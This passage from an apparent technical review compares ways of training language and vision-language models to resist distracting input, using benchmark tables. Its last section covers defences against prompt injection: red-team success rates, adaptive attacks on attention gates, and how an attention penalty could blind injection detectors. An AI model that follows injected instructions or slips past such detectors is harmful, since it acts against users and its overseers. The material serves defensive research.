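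Another possible cause is that the model answers from the wrong image. When asked which of six images a question concerned, LLaVA-OneVision chose correctly only 26 to 34% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly more than 81% of the time on every benchmark, but its average accuracy still fell by 13.1 points. Naming the relevant image in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of those points and made circular accuracy worse.

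| Qwen2.5-VL | Average accuracy, ordinary prompt | Average accuracy, image named | Circular accuracy, ordinary prompt | Circular accuracy, image named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distractors | 80.5 | | 70.7 | |
| One distractor | 76.8 | 74.2 | 64.9 | 52.5 |
| Five distractors | 67.4 | 69.7 | 51.4 | 45.6 |

Huynh and colleagues conclude that distractors do harm even when the model knows which image to use. Judging by the table, naming the image may help more than the 2.3 points suggest. Going from one distractor to five lowered average accuracy by 9.4 points with the ordinary prompt but only 4.5 when the prompt named the image. The prompt that named the image also worded the answer-format instruction differently, which may itself have lowered accuracy, and there is no clean result with that wording for comparison. Accuracy returned to its clean level when the researchers removed the other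 images after a correct choice, but that test used the ordinary wording.

### Blocking the routes from distractor to answer

Attention knockouts avoid this problem because they leave the prompt unchanged. Huynh and colleagues applied them to the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL (9 to 17 of 28, counting from zero), with five distractors in the input. They tested 2,323 questions that the model answered correctly only without distractors and 4,118 that it answered correctly both with and without them, as measured by circular accuracy.

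| Attention blocked | Failures repaired | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| From every other position to the distractors | 56% | 5% |
| From all text after the images to the distractors | 47% | 5% |
| From the last position only to the distractors | 3% | 2% |
| From each image to everything before it | 10% | 57% |

The second knockout includes the third, since the last position is part of the text after the images. The second repaired about 1,090 answers and lost about 210, while the third, which blocked only the last position, repaired about as many as it lost. Nearly all of the second knockout's effect therefore came from blocking the other text, mainly the question and its options. The distractors' content evidently entered the vectors of the question's tokens first and reached the answer from there.

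The attention weights at the last position barely reflected this. Averaged over layers, that position gave images 3.6% of its attention on clean inputs and 5.1% with five distractors, although the number of image tokens had grown sixfold. A penalty on that position alone would have missed the main route by which distractors affected the answer, as it would in the text models of Kukreja and colleagues.

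The effect also depended on the layer. Blocking the text's attention to distractors repaired 19% of failures when applied in the early layers, 47% in the middle layers and 7% in the late layers. Blocking it in all layers repaired 57%, so blocking it in the nine middle layers alone achieved most of the effect. The broadest knockout, applied in every layer, repaired only 76%. The markers between images and the altered positions of the remaining tokens may explain some of the failures it did not repair.

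### The training comparison

Knockouts can be used only when it is known which images are distractors. To train a model that doesn't need this information, Huynh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL with LoRA on 12,708 questions from datasets other than the five test benchmarks. One version used distractor augmentation alone. The others added either the consistency loss or a mask, applied in both training and use, that restricted each image's attention to itself in layers 14 to 27. The table gives circular accuracy averaged over the five benchmarks. The last column is the clean score minus the average with distractors.

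| Training | Clean | Five distractors | Average with distractors | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 51.4 | 59.3 | 11.4 |
| Distractor augmentation | 72.0 | 64.1 | 66.6 | 5.4 |
| Augmentation and masking between images | 72.8 | 63.0 | 67.0 | 5.8 |
| Augmentation and consistency loss, λ = 0.1 | 73.7 | 63.8 | 67.1 | 6.6 |
| Augmentation and consistency loss, λ = 0.5 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 5.4 |
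| Augmentation and consistency loss, λ = 1 | 74.8 | 67.0 | 69.6 | 5.2 |
| Augmentation and consistency loss, λ = 2 | 73.5 | 65.2 | 67.8 | 5.7 |

On inputs with distractors, the best model scored 10.3 points higher than the original. Augmentation alone accounted for 7.3 of those points, and the consistency loss added the other 3.0 at its best setting. When λ was too high, the consistency loss added only 1.2.

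Augmentation cut the drop caused by distractors (last column) from 11.4 points to 5.4, and adding the consistency loss reduced it only to 5.2. The model trained with the consistency loss was more accurate on every kind of input, including clean ones, than the model trained on augmentation alone, but it was hardly less distractible.

About three fifths of the consistency loss's 3-point average gain over augmentation came from one benchmark, MIMIC, where augmentation alone lowered the clean score from 68.0% to 61.2% and the version with the consistency loss kept it at 67.9%. On CV-Bench, the consistency loss did slightly worse than augmentation alone. The results are also noisy. On CLEVR, a test of reasoning about object sizes, the score with distractors went from 77.9 to 76.1, 75.0, 82.1 and 78.4 as λ rose from 0 to 2, which doesn't look like a smooth effect of λ.

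It is unclear why the clean scores are higher. The target p_0 comes from the model in training, not the original model, so the loss doesn't directly preserve the original's abilities. The loss may work partly as a general regulariser, as Shrestha and colleagues suspected of losses that guide a model towards image regions. A useful control would apply the same loss to pairs of inputs without the alteration under study. *Shuffle the Context* (2026), which trains models to give stable answers when token positions change, includes such a control.

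Training also changed the attention weights, although no loss acted on them. The question's tokens attended less to the distractors and more to the relevant image, mostly in the middle layers where knockouts had repaired the most failures. This happened with augmentation alone and with the consistency loss. Lower attention to distractors can therefore result from training on correct answers, without a penalty on attention, as it partly did in Xing and Gulla's dialogue models.

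Huynh and colleagues didn't test an attention penalty. The closest method they compared is the mask between images, which still lets the question's tokens attend to every distractor, the route that mattered most. The masked model's result does illustrate how much training with a mask can differ from a knockout. Applying a similar mask to the middle layers without training eliminated 57% of correct answers, yet a model trained with a mask in later layers did as well as one trained with augmentation alone. These results all concern images, and the trained models are all versions of one 7-billion-parameter model.

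### An earlier version for long documents

A similar idea for text came from Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Distraction in Long-Context Language Models by Focused Learning*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on questions about long inputs and paired each input with a shortened copy that kept only the relevant passages. A retriever chose the passages, except where the dataset already marked them. The model trained on both versions, with an additional contrastive loss on its internal vectors:

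R_i = −log [ exp(sim(h_i, h′_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(h_i, h′_j) / τ) ]

Here h_i is the vector at the end of the full sequence i, h′_i is the vector at the end of its shortened copy, and the sum runs over the shortened copies of all examples in the batch. Sim is the cosine similarity, and τ is a scale that the model learns. A second term swaps the roles of full and shortened inputs. Suppose a batch has two examples, τ is 0.5, and the first full input has a similarity of 0.8 to its own copy and 0.2 to the other copy. The loss is log(1 + e^(−1.2)), or 0.26. The loss falls as the model gives the two versions of an example more similar vectors and gives different examples less similar vectors.

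Each vector comes after the correct answer in the training text, so the loss constrains the answer predictions only indirectly. The KL term acts on the answer probabilities themselves.

In the main test, each input had 10 to 50 documents, one of which contained the answer. Averaged over five input lengths, accuracy was 44.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.1% with the full method. As the number of documents rose from 10 to 50, accuracy fell by 11.6 points after ordinary fine-tuning and by 9.0 points with the full method. The model with ordinary fine-tuning reached 46.0% when a retriever picked one document for it at test time. The best result, 52.0%, came from combining the new training with a retriever that moved the most relevant documents to the end of the input.

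Removing parts of the method shows what each contributed. Qasper contains questions about a single scientific paper, with the evidence marked by people.

| Training | Qasper (F1) | 50 documents (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Full inputs only | 48.7 | 40.0 |
| Full inputs and shortened copies | 59.5 | 39.0 |
| Both, with the contrastive loss | 59.6 | 43.4 |

On Qasper, the whole gain came from the shortened copies, and the contrastive loss added almost nothing. On the 500-question test with 50 documents, the contrastive loss added 4.4 points, but that is only 22 answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss matters more when the distractors are entirely unrelated to the question. Their attention maps for one question show the trained model attending only to the relevant document. As with images, training shifted the attention without applying a loss to the attention weights.

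Later methods keep the paired inputs but compare predictions instead of end-of-sequence vectors. *OPSDL* (2026) trains a model to match, from a long context, its own predictions from a short one. Training also lowers the probability of tokens that become more likely only in the long context, which the method treats as signs of invention or distraction. *Shuffle the Context* found that matching the model's own output on the unaltered input worked better than adding the altered inputs to the training data. *EchoDistill* (2026) found the same for questions about noisy sound recordings. A model that learned from its own answers on clean recordings scored 62.9% on noisy ones, compared with 60.3% after training on the noisy recordings alone. Both scores were far below the 76.6% on clean recordings. Neither of these last two results involves irrelevant text.

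### Augmentation with retrieved passages

Augmentation alone can make a model largely robust to irrelevant text. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2-13B to answer questions using a search engine. Each training example contained, with equal probability, the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage retrieved for a different question. They used 1,000 questions from one dataset and about 400 to 500 from each of two datasets of multi-step questions. Training took at most three and a half hours on one GPU.

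They compared this model with one trained without passages and one trained only on top results. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Dataset and passage at test time | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Natural Questions, random passage | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA, top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
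| 2WikiMQA, random passage | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA, top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
| StrategyQA, random passage | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

Compared with training on top results, training on the mixture raised scores with random passages by about 3 points on average and barely changed scores with top results. The model therefore learned to resist useless passages without losing the benefit of useful ones. With random passages, it came within 0.6 points of the first model's scores without passages (34.1, 42.2 and 69.8 on the three datasets). But that baseline comes from a separate model. Yoran and colleagues don't report how the mixture-trained model did without passages, so we don't know how much random passages lowered its accuracy.

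They also tried a filter that leaves the answering model unchanged. A small second model checked whether a passage supported the answer, and if not, the system answered without the passage. This removed nearly all the harm from random passages but also discarded useful ones. On 2WikiMQA, Llama-2-13B without fine-tuning scored 56.0 with the top search result and 39.9 with the filter added.

More recent work suggests that elaborate mixtures may not be necessary. *On the Diminishing Returns of Complex Robust RAG Training* (2025) compared several strategies for training models to cope with poor search results and found that sophisticated strategies helped less as models became more capable. For strong models, training with random documents did as well or better. Developers still use graded mixtures. *OpenDecoder* (2026) replaces half of the retrieved documents in training with partly relevant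 and irrelevant ones. In *Lost in the Noise*, however, fine-tuning on inputs with distractors lowered most of the scores, and a reward for using the right information worked better.

### Ignoring text or judging it

Keeping the answer stable is the right goal only when the added text should have no effect. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, studied hints such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. They trained Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four kinds of consistency training, which required the output tokens, internal vectors, attention patterns or rates of sampled answers to match with and without the hint. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had not learned to tell them apart.

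Training should keep a model's answers stable when the inserted text is a true distractor. But if some of that text resembles text the model ought to use, the model may learn to ignore useful text too. An attention penalty carries the same risk. Yoran and colleagues' training mixture guards against it by including useful passages, so that the model is also rewarded for using what it reads.

Like an attention penalty, the version that matches attention patterns acts on attention weights, but it requires attention to be similar with and without the hint, not low on the hint. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), an earlier comparison of constraints on outputs and on internal vectors, reports that training on outputs defended better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Training on internal vectors had almost no effect on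 how often the model refused harmless requests. The researchers had expected the internal method to be more effective. These results don't settle how an attention penalty would compare, but they are a reason not to assume that constraining a model's internals works better than constraining its outputs.

### What each method requires

| Method | Distractor positions | Clean copy of the input | Attention weights | Extra computation in training |
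|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor augmentation | No | No | No | Longer inputs only |
| Attention penalty | Yes | No | Yes | Storing the weights, or a second attention calculation in each penalised layer |
| Consistency loss | No | Yes | No | A pass over the clean copy |
| Contrastive loss | No | Yes | No | A pass over the clean copy, with several examples in each batch |

An experimenter who inserts the distractors already has the labels and the clean copy. The extra pass over the clean copy also adds relatively little computation if the distractors are long. In Wu and colleagues' 50-document test, the copy with only the relevant document was about a fiftieth as long as the full input. Huynh and colleagues already trained on the clean version of every question, so their consistency loss needed almost no further computation.

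The requirements matter more for naturally long inputs, where nobody knows which parts are irrelevant. An attention penalty needs labels for the irrelevant parts, and a consistency loss needs a copy of the input without them, so a person or a program must first find those parts. Mistakes at this stage can lower scores substantially. On Qasper, Wu and colleagues' method scored 59.6 with evidence marked by people and at most 51.3 with passages chosen by a retriever. Augmentation avoids the problem because it needs only correct answers.

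A consistency loss can also work without a clean copy of the prompt. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) trains a model to respond the same way to differently formatted prompts, with no clean version among them. It compares every pair of versions using a symmetric divergence, so neither is the fixed target. The same approach could compare a model's answers to one question surrounded by different distractors, but if every set of distractors misled the model in the same way, the loss would not penalize it.

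Access to the model also limits which methods can be used. An attention penalty requires code that can read the attention weights and pass gradients through them, and the KL term requires the model's probabilities during training. Someone who can only submit examples to a commercial fine-tuning service can use augmentation, or collect the model's answers to clean inputs and submit them as targets for the same inputs with distractors.

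## Which new inputs the training carries over to

All of these methods train a model on chosen distractors, but the distractors in later inputs may differ in wording, position, amount or subject. Training rewards any pattern that separates the inserted text from the rest of the input, including patterns that don't hold on new inputs.

### An early warning from reading comprehension

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) gave an early example of how narrow the learned resistance can be. It used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a phrase from the paragraph. A program changed some words of each question and combined it with a made-up answer to form a statement, which crowd workers then corrected. One question asked which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. A model changed its answer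 from John Elway, which was correct, to "Jeff Dean" after Jia and Liang added a sentence saying that quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV.

Each question had up to five such sentences, and each model was scored on the one that harmed it most. The average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4 across 16 published models.

They then retrained one of the models, BiDAF, using distractor augmentation, which means training on the original questions plus copies with a program-written sentence added to the end of the paragraph.

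| Test questions | Original training (F1) | Training with added sentences (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| Same kind of sentence, at the end | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| New fake answers, sentence at the beginning | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The training recovered 87% of the lost score on the familiar kind of distracting sentence but only 12% on the new kind. Jia and Liang suggest that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. The program that generated the sentences had one fake answer for each of 26 answer types, such as "Jeff Dean" for a person, so the list was short enough to memorise. The new version moved the distracting sentence away from the end and used different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" for a person. Because both changed together, the experiment can't show which change reduced the recovery more.

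A change in wording mattered much less. The model trained on the program's raw sentences, which were sometimes ungrammatical, but scored 70.4 on sentences that people had corrected.

### Labelling the inserted sentence

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether it helps to tell the model which tokens are distractors. An attention penalty uses the same labels, but they used them to train a filter. One network decides which tokens to keep, and a second network answers from those tokens alone. The loss has three parts:

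L = L_answer + λ₁ · L_filter + λ₂ · (number of tokens kept)

L_filter grows when the filter keeps inserted tokens or drops original ones. A program like Jia and Liang's generated the inserted sentences, which were placed at random positions. The model was tested on SQuAD, on MultiRC, where it judges whether a proposed answer is correct, and on FEVER, where it judges whether a passage supports a claim. The last three columns give scores with an inserted sentence.

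| Model and test | Clean, ordinary training | Ordinary training | Augmentation | Augmentation and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, MultiRC | 68.6 | 62.6 | 61.6 | 66.2 |
| BERT, FEVER | 88.2 | 78.9 | 84.8 | 87.7 |
| BERT, SQuAD | 86.4 | 62.8 | 80.4 | 83.1 |
| RoBERTa, MultiRC | 82.6 | 76.5 | 82.9 | 85.1 |
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 93.5 | 83.0 | 92.7 | 93.4 |
| RoBERTa, SQuAD | 93.2 | 81.0 | 90.4 | 91.4 |

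On average, augmentation raised the score by 8.0 points and the filter added another 2.4. Using ten altered copies of each example instead of one did not help on average, so the filter's advantage doesn't come from training on more distractors. Some of the advantage could still come from the extra network, because the comparison doesn't include a filter trained on the same data without the distractor labels.

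SQuAD also tests the filter on new wording, because the filter trained only on the program's sentences and people had rewritten the test sentences. The filter kept 27.8% of the inserted tokens with BERT and 16.1% with RoBERTa. On the other two tests, where the program wrote the sentences, it kept between 0.2% and 6.0%. The tests differ in other ways too, but the filter had probably learned to recognise some of the program's phrasing. On SQuAD, it still removed enough of the rewritten sentences to recover most of the lost score.

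### A new position

Zhang and colleagues inserted distracting sentences at random positions, which avoided one of the problems in Jia and Liang's experiment. When the position of distractors is predictable, the model can easily use it as a shortcut, as it probably did in Xing and Gulla's dialogue experiment, where distractors never came last.

Models can also be sensitive to a distractor's position without any training on distractors. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar two-part model that had learned what to keep through training on the task alone. On SQuAD, a misleading sentence lowered the model's F1 score from 77.1 to 40.9 when placed at the beginning, but only to 72.1 when placed at the end. A test that always adds distractors at the end could therefore make this model look robust.

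Random placement covers only the positions that occur in training. Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, studied Laya, a small model that reads a question, its answer options and a text together and chooses an option. They compared the released model with two fine-tuned versions. The short-text version trained on 2,818 mostly short texts. The long-document version also used distractor augmentation, training on 761 copies in which the relevant text sat at a random point among 100 to 900 words of office boilerplate.

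The test documents were 1,800 tokens long, and the input limit was large enough to hold everything. When the relevant text came first, the short-text version was 81.9% accurate and the long-document version 84.2%. With 100 tokens of boilerplate in front of it, the short-text version fell to 34.5% and the long-document version to 74.0%. The long-document version stayed at about 74% until the relevant text was 800 tokens in, but scored 53% when it was 1,000 or 1,500 tokens in. Its training inputs had a limit of 1,024 tokens, so it had never learned to find relevant text that far from the start.

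### More irrelevant text

These figures could also mean that the long-document version fails when a document contains more irrelevant text than the training documents did. To separate the two explanations, Khan and T varied the document's length while keeping the relevant text either 100 tokens from the start or at the very end. The table gives the long-document version's accuracy.

| Document length in tokens | Relevant text near the start | Relevant text at the end |
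|---|---|---|
| 400 | 67% | 83% |
| 800 | 66% | 75% |
| 1,200 | 69% | 72% |
| 2,000 | 76% | 59% |

Adding text after the relevant part did no harm, even at twice the training length, but adding text before it was harmful, probably in part because this pushed the relevant text into unfamiliar positions. Some of the longest documents slightly exceeded the input limit, so missing text accounts for part of the final drop to 59%.

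The result may not hold for models that generate text from left to right. Laya's encoder lets every token attend to both earlier and later tokens, and the question always comes first in its input. In a chatbot, the question often comes last, so any irrelevant text after the relevant passage lies between that passage and the question.

### Distractors that resemble the task

Khan and T also changed the kind of distractor, again without cutting anything off. The table gives accuracy with 300 tokens of added text.

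| Added text | Released model | Short-text version | Long-document version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 95% | 94% |
| Office boilerplate | 52% | 54% | 76% |
| Encyclopedic sentences | 61% | 60% | 72% |
| Texts from other tasks | 46% | 52% | 48% |
| Neutral texts from the sentiment task | 84% | 45% | 64% |

The last row covers only sentiment questions, on which all three models scored 100% without distractors. With the neutral texts added, the released model scored 84%, but the short-text version fell to 45%. Fine-tuning had made the model better on clean inputs but much easier to distract with text from its own task. It may have become easier to distract because nearly all its training inputs were short and fully relevant, so training rarely required it to ignore any text.

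Training with boilerplate undid only part of this damage. Averaged over all amounts and positions of irrelevant text, the long-document version beat the short-text version by 19.2 points with boilerplate and by 13.2 with encyclopedic sentences, which it had not been trained on. With texts from other tasks it was 2.0 points worse, which is within the margin of error. The resistance to distraction carried over to a new neutral subject but not to text that looked like the model's usual input.

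These results are tentative because each version was trained only once, and the published margins of error imply that the 84% and 45% come from only about 26 questions. The neutral texts are also not strictly irrelevant, because a reader asked for the sentiment of a document with one complaint and many neutral remarks might reasonably answer "neutral". The texts from other tasks could also express sentiment or describe faults. But this ambiguity affects all three models, so it doesn't explain why the short-text version did so much worse than the released one.

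Chen and colleagues found that training on unrelated distractors can help with related ones. They inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalized the models for selecting them. They tested the models on passages with a distractor made by altering the claim to be checked, such as "Jason Bourne was unmarried" in a passage about Jennifer Lopez. The table shows how much these distractors lowered accuracy on FEVER.

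| Model | Drop before the extra training | Drop after it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, trained without human labels | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| Filter, trained with human labels | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Full text, with sentence selection as a side task | 14.8 | 13.1 |

The third model learned to identify irrelevant sentences but still answered from the whole text, and it gained much less. Learning to recognise a distractor therefore helped little unless the model also had to answer without it. An attention penalty falls between these two designs because it reduces a distractor's direct influence without removing it.

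The two experiments may have produced different results because their documents were built differently. A sentence about Jason Bourne and a random Wikipedia sentence are both out of place on a page about Jennifer Lopez, so a filter could learn to drop whatever doesn't fit the page. Khan and T's documents consisted mostly of unrelated text, so they had no main subject for the distractors to differ from.

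### Inputs without distractors

Models that resisted distractors usually lost little accuracy on clean inputs. Jia and Liang's model scored 0.7 points lower, and Khan and T's scored 1 point lower. The filters of Zhang and colleagues matched or beat the ordinary models in four of six cases and scored at most 1.1 points lower in the other two.

The main exception is training with too few clean examples. When Zhang and colleagues used ten altered copies of each example and no filter, scores on clean SQuAD data fell from 86.4 to 82.2 for BERT and from 93.2 to 89.9 for RoBERTa.

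A different problem arises when the input contains only distractors. Given 800 tokens of boilerplate and no relevant text, the long-document version of Laya chose an answer with an average confidence of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for the short-text version and 0.57 for the released model. Every document used to train the long-document version contained the relevant text. The training for the document filter in *AttnComp* included cases where the relevant text was missing.

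### When the extra text is useful

Whether a text is relevant depends on the question. The sentence saying that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months is irrelevant to the cost of Maria's soap. But it would be the only relevant sentence if the question were how many times the neighbour buys shampoo in 50 months. The label used in an attention penalty shows only that the sentence was a distractor in one example.

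A penalty on attention to an irrelevant passage could train a model to attend less to that passage even when a question needs it. Attention to the passage depends on the passage's keys and the queries of later tokens. In a model that reads from left to right, a passage that comes before the question has the same keys whatever the question is, so only the queries can depend on the question. The penalty can therefore lower attention either by changing the keys, which affects every question, or by changing the queries for questions that don't need the passage.

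Suppose the passage has an attention score of 2 for a question that needs it and 1 for a question that doesn't, and the only other token has a score of 1 in both cases. The passage receives 73% of the attention for the first question and 50% for the second. If training changes the keys so that both of the passage's scores fall by 3, its share drops to 5% for the question that doesn't need it, as intended, but also to 12% for the question that does.

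If all the training distractors have a recognisable style, the model can easily reduce the penalty by changing the keys for text in that style. If the same passages are distractors for some questions and contain the answer to others, as may be the case for some passages in Yoran and colleagues' training mixture, the model has to use the question to tell whether a passage is a distractor.

Focusing the penalty on certain attention heads might also preserve attention to useful text, since the heads that respond to irrelevant context are partly different from those that respond to useful context. But this works only if the chosen heads respond to relevance rather than some other feature of the text.

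A model can learn to judge relevance by word choice. Chen and colleagues trained a filter to pick out words that show how clean a hotel is, then added sentences about a car. In the car sentences, the filter selected "clean" or "dirty" 98.5% of the time and "old" or "new" 50% of the time. It had learned which words usually matter but not to check what they described. A distractor penalty could cause the opposite error, making a model ignore certain words even when they describe the right thing.

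An experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some direct evidence that models can neglect useful text. They trained one version of their filter to keep only the words that people had marked as evidence, and another, using distractor labels, to keep everything except the inserted sentence. With BERT on MultiRC, the first version kept 57.6% of the marked words and the second kept 98.6%. In one example, Susan sent a thank-you card to each of the five friends who came to her party. The first version dropped the number of friends, and the model wrongly rejected "5" as the number of cards. Despite such errors, the first version scored higher than the second on this test when distractors were present, 69.4% against 66.2%. With RoBERTa it scored lower, 82.5% against 85.1%.

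Chen and colleagues' results support labelling known distractors instead of trying to label everything relevant. Their extra training labelled only the Wikipedia sentences as unwanted, and it did not cause general neglect of text. After this training, the filter trained without human labels kept the misleading sentence in 9% of cases, down from 56%, and the useful sentence in 71%, up from 66%. However, it kept neither sentence in 25% of cases, up from 12%.

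Each of these shortcuts needs its own test. Each test should compare the model with one trained on the same questions without distractors, because some of the altered inputs may simply be harder.

| Possible shortcut | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Ignoring a position | Put the useful text where the distractors were in training |
| Ignoring a style | Write the useful fact in the style of the training distractors |
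| Rejecting familiar wrong answers | Ask questions to which one of those answers is correct |
| Neglecting context in general | Keep a former distractor in the input and ask a question that only it can answer |

The last test is the most important for an attention penalty because it changes only the question. If the model answers correctly, it can still use the passage. If it fails where the comparison model succeeds, training has taught it to ignore the passage itself. A good score on inputs with distractors can't distinguish these cases, because ignoring the passage is correct there.

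### Text written to mislead

The misleading sentences in these experiments came from fixed rules, but a real attacker can keep changing the text until it works. The best-known example is prompt injection, in which someone puts an instruction in a document, web page or tool result, hoping a model will follow it.

Instructions in untrusted text are in one respect easier to defend against than ordinary distraction. *SecPO* (2026) defines the problem as one in which the system tells the model which parts of the input it can trust, and the model should not follow instructions in the rest. Whether a part is trusted depends on its source, not on the question. The definition excludes cases where the model has to work out for itself what to trust, and cases where it should follow an instruction in the data because it fits the user's request.

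*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* tests labelled blocks and distractor augmentation against injections. The researchers trained two Granite models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and compared them with versions trained on ordinary chat formatting. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Type of attack | 3B, ordinary | 3B, LLMON | 8B, ordinary | 8B, LLMON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
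| Injection in a text, public benchmark | 100.0% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0.02% |
| Injection in a tool result, public benchmark | 99.2% | 5.6% | 52.8% | 3.1% |
| Injection in the data, red team | 97.2% | 15.4% | 99.3% | 20.2% |
| Attack in the user's own message, red team | 82.4% | 62.9% | 90.8% | 67.3% |
| Attack over several turns, red team | 85.0% | 72.0% | 85.0% | 63.0% |

The defence was much less effective against the red team, a group of testers who generated many variations on known attacks, than on the public benchmarks. The red team's injections succeeded more often when they fell outside the training distribution than within it (21.0% versus 9.7% for the smaller model, and 24.1% versus 16.4% for the larger one), so most, but not all, of the protection carried over to new attacks. The labels offer little protection when the attacker is the user, because the harmful instruction is then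 in the part of the input the model is supposed to follow.

The improvement can't be credited to distractor augmentation alone. Besides about 133,000 examples with distractors, training included about 130,000 with simulated injections and a final stage that used preferences about injections. The researchers didn't train versions that left out each of these parts in turn. The method also lowered the larger model's average score on six kinds of general ability from 74.2 to 72.8, with mathematics falling from 84.1 to 79.6.

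Attention again changed even though the training included no loss on attention. When several instructions were present, the correct one received 87% of the smaller LLMON model's attention to instructions in one of the later layers, compared with 38% for the ordinary model. However, the ordinary model had not been trained on the notation that identifies the correct instruction, so its attention could hardly have singled that instruction out. According to the paper, these measurements are correlations and do not establish how the defence works.

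*Heads of Security* (2026) controls attention more directly, by adding a small set of learned gates, one for each of the heads involved, that adjust how attention is divided between trusted and untrusted tokens. The gates can't simply block attention to untrusted text, because the model has to reason about that text without following instructions in it. Unlike a distractor penalty, the gates use the trust labels whenever the model runs, not only during training.

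The paper tests the gates against attacks that adapt to the defence. One attack, which uses only the model's outputs, succeeded 97% of the time against the unprotected GPT-OSS-20B, 85% of the time against SecAlign++, a defence based on fine-tuning, and 10% of the time with the gates. A second attack, with access to the model's internals, could reach the same success rate with the gates as against the other two models, but needed three times as much computation.

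Other defences monitor the model's attention without training it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tests a detector that looks for unusual attention patterns, on the assumption that malicious instructions draw attention away from the original ones. *BASIS* (2026) trains simple classifiers on how individual heads divide attention between the developer's instructions and the data. The classifiers predict whether an injection is present and whether the model will follow it.

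An attention penalty could remove the signal that such detectors rely on without stopping every attack. Anyone who combines the two would have to retrain the detector after the model is trained with the penalty, and test it on the attacks that still succeed.
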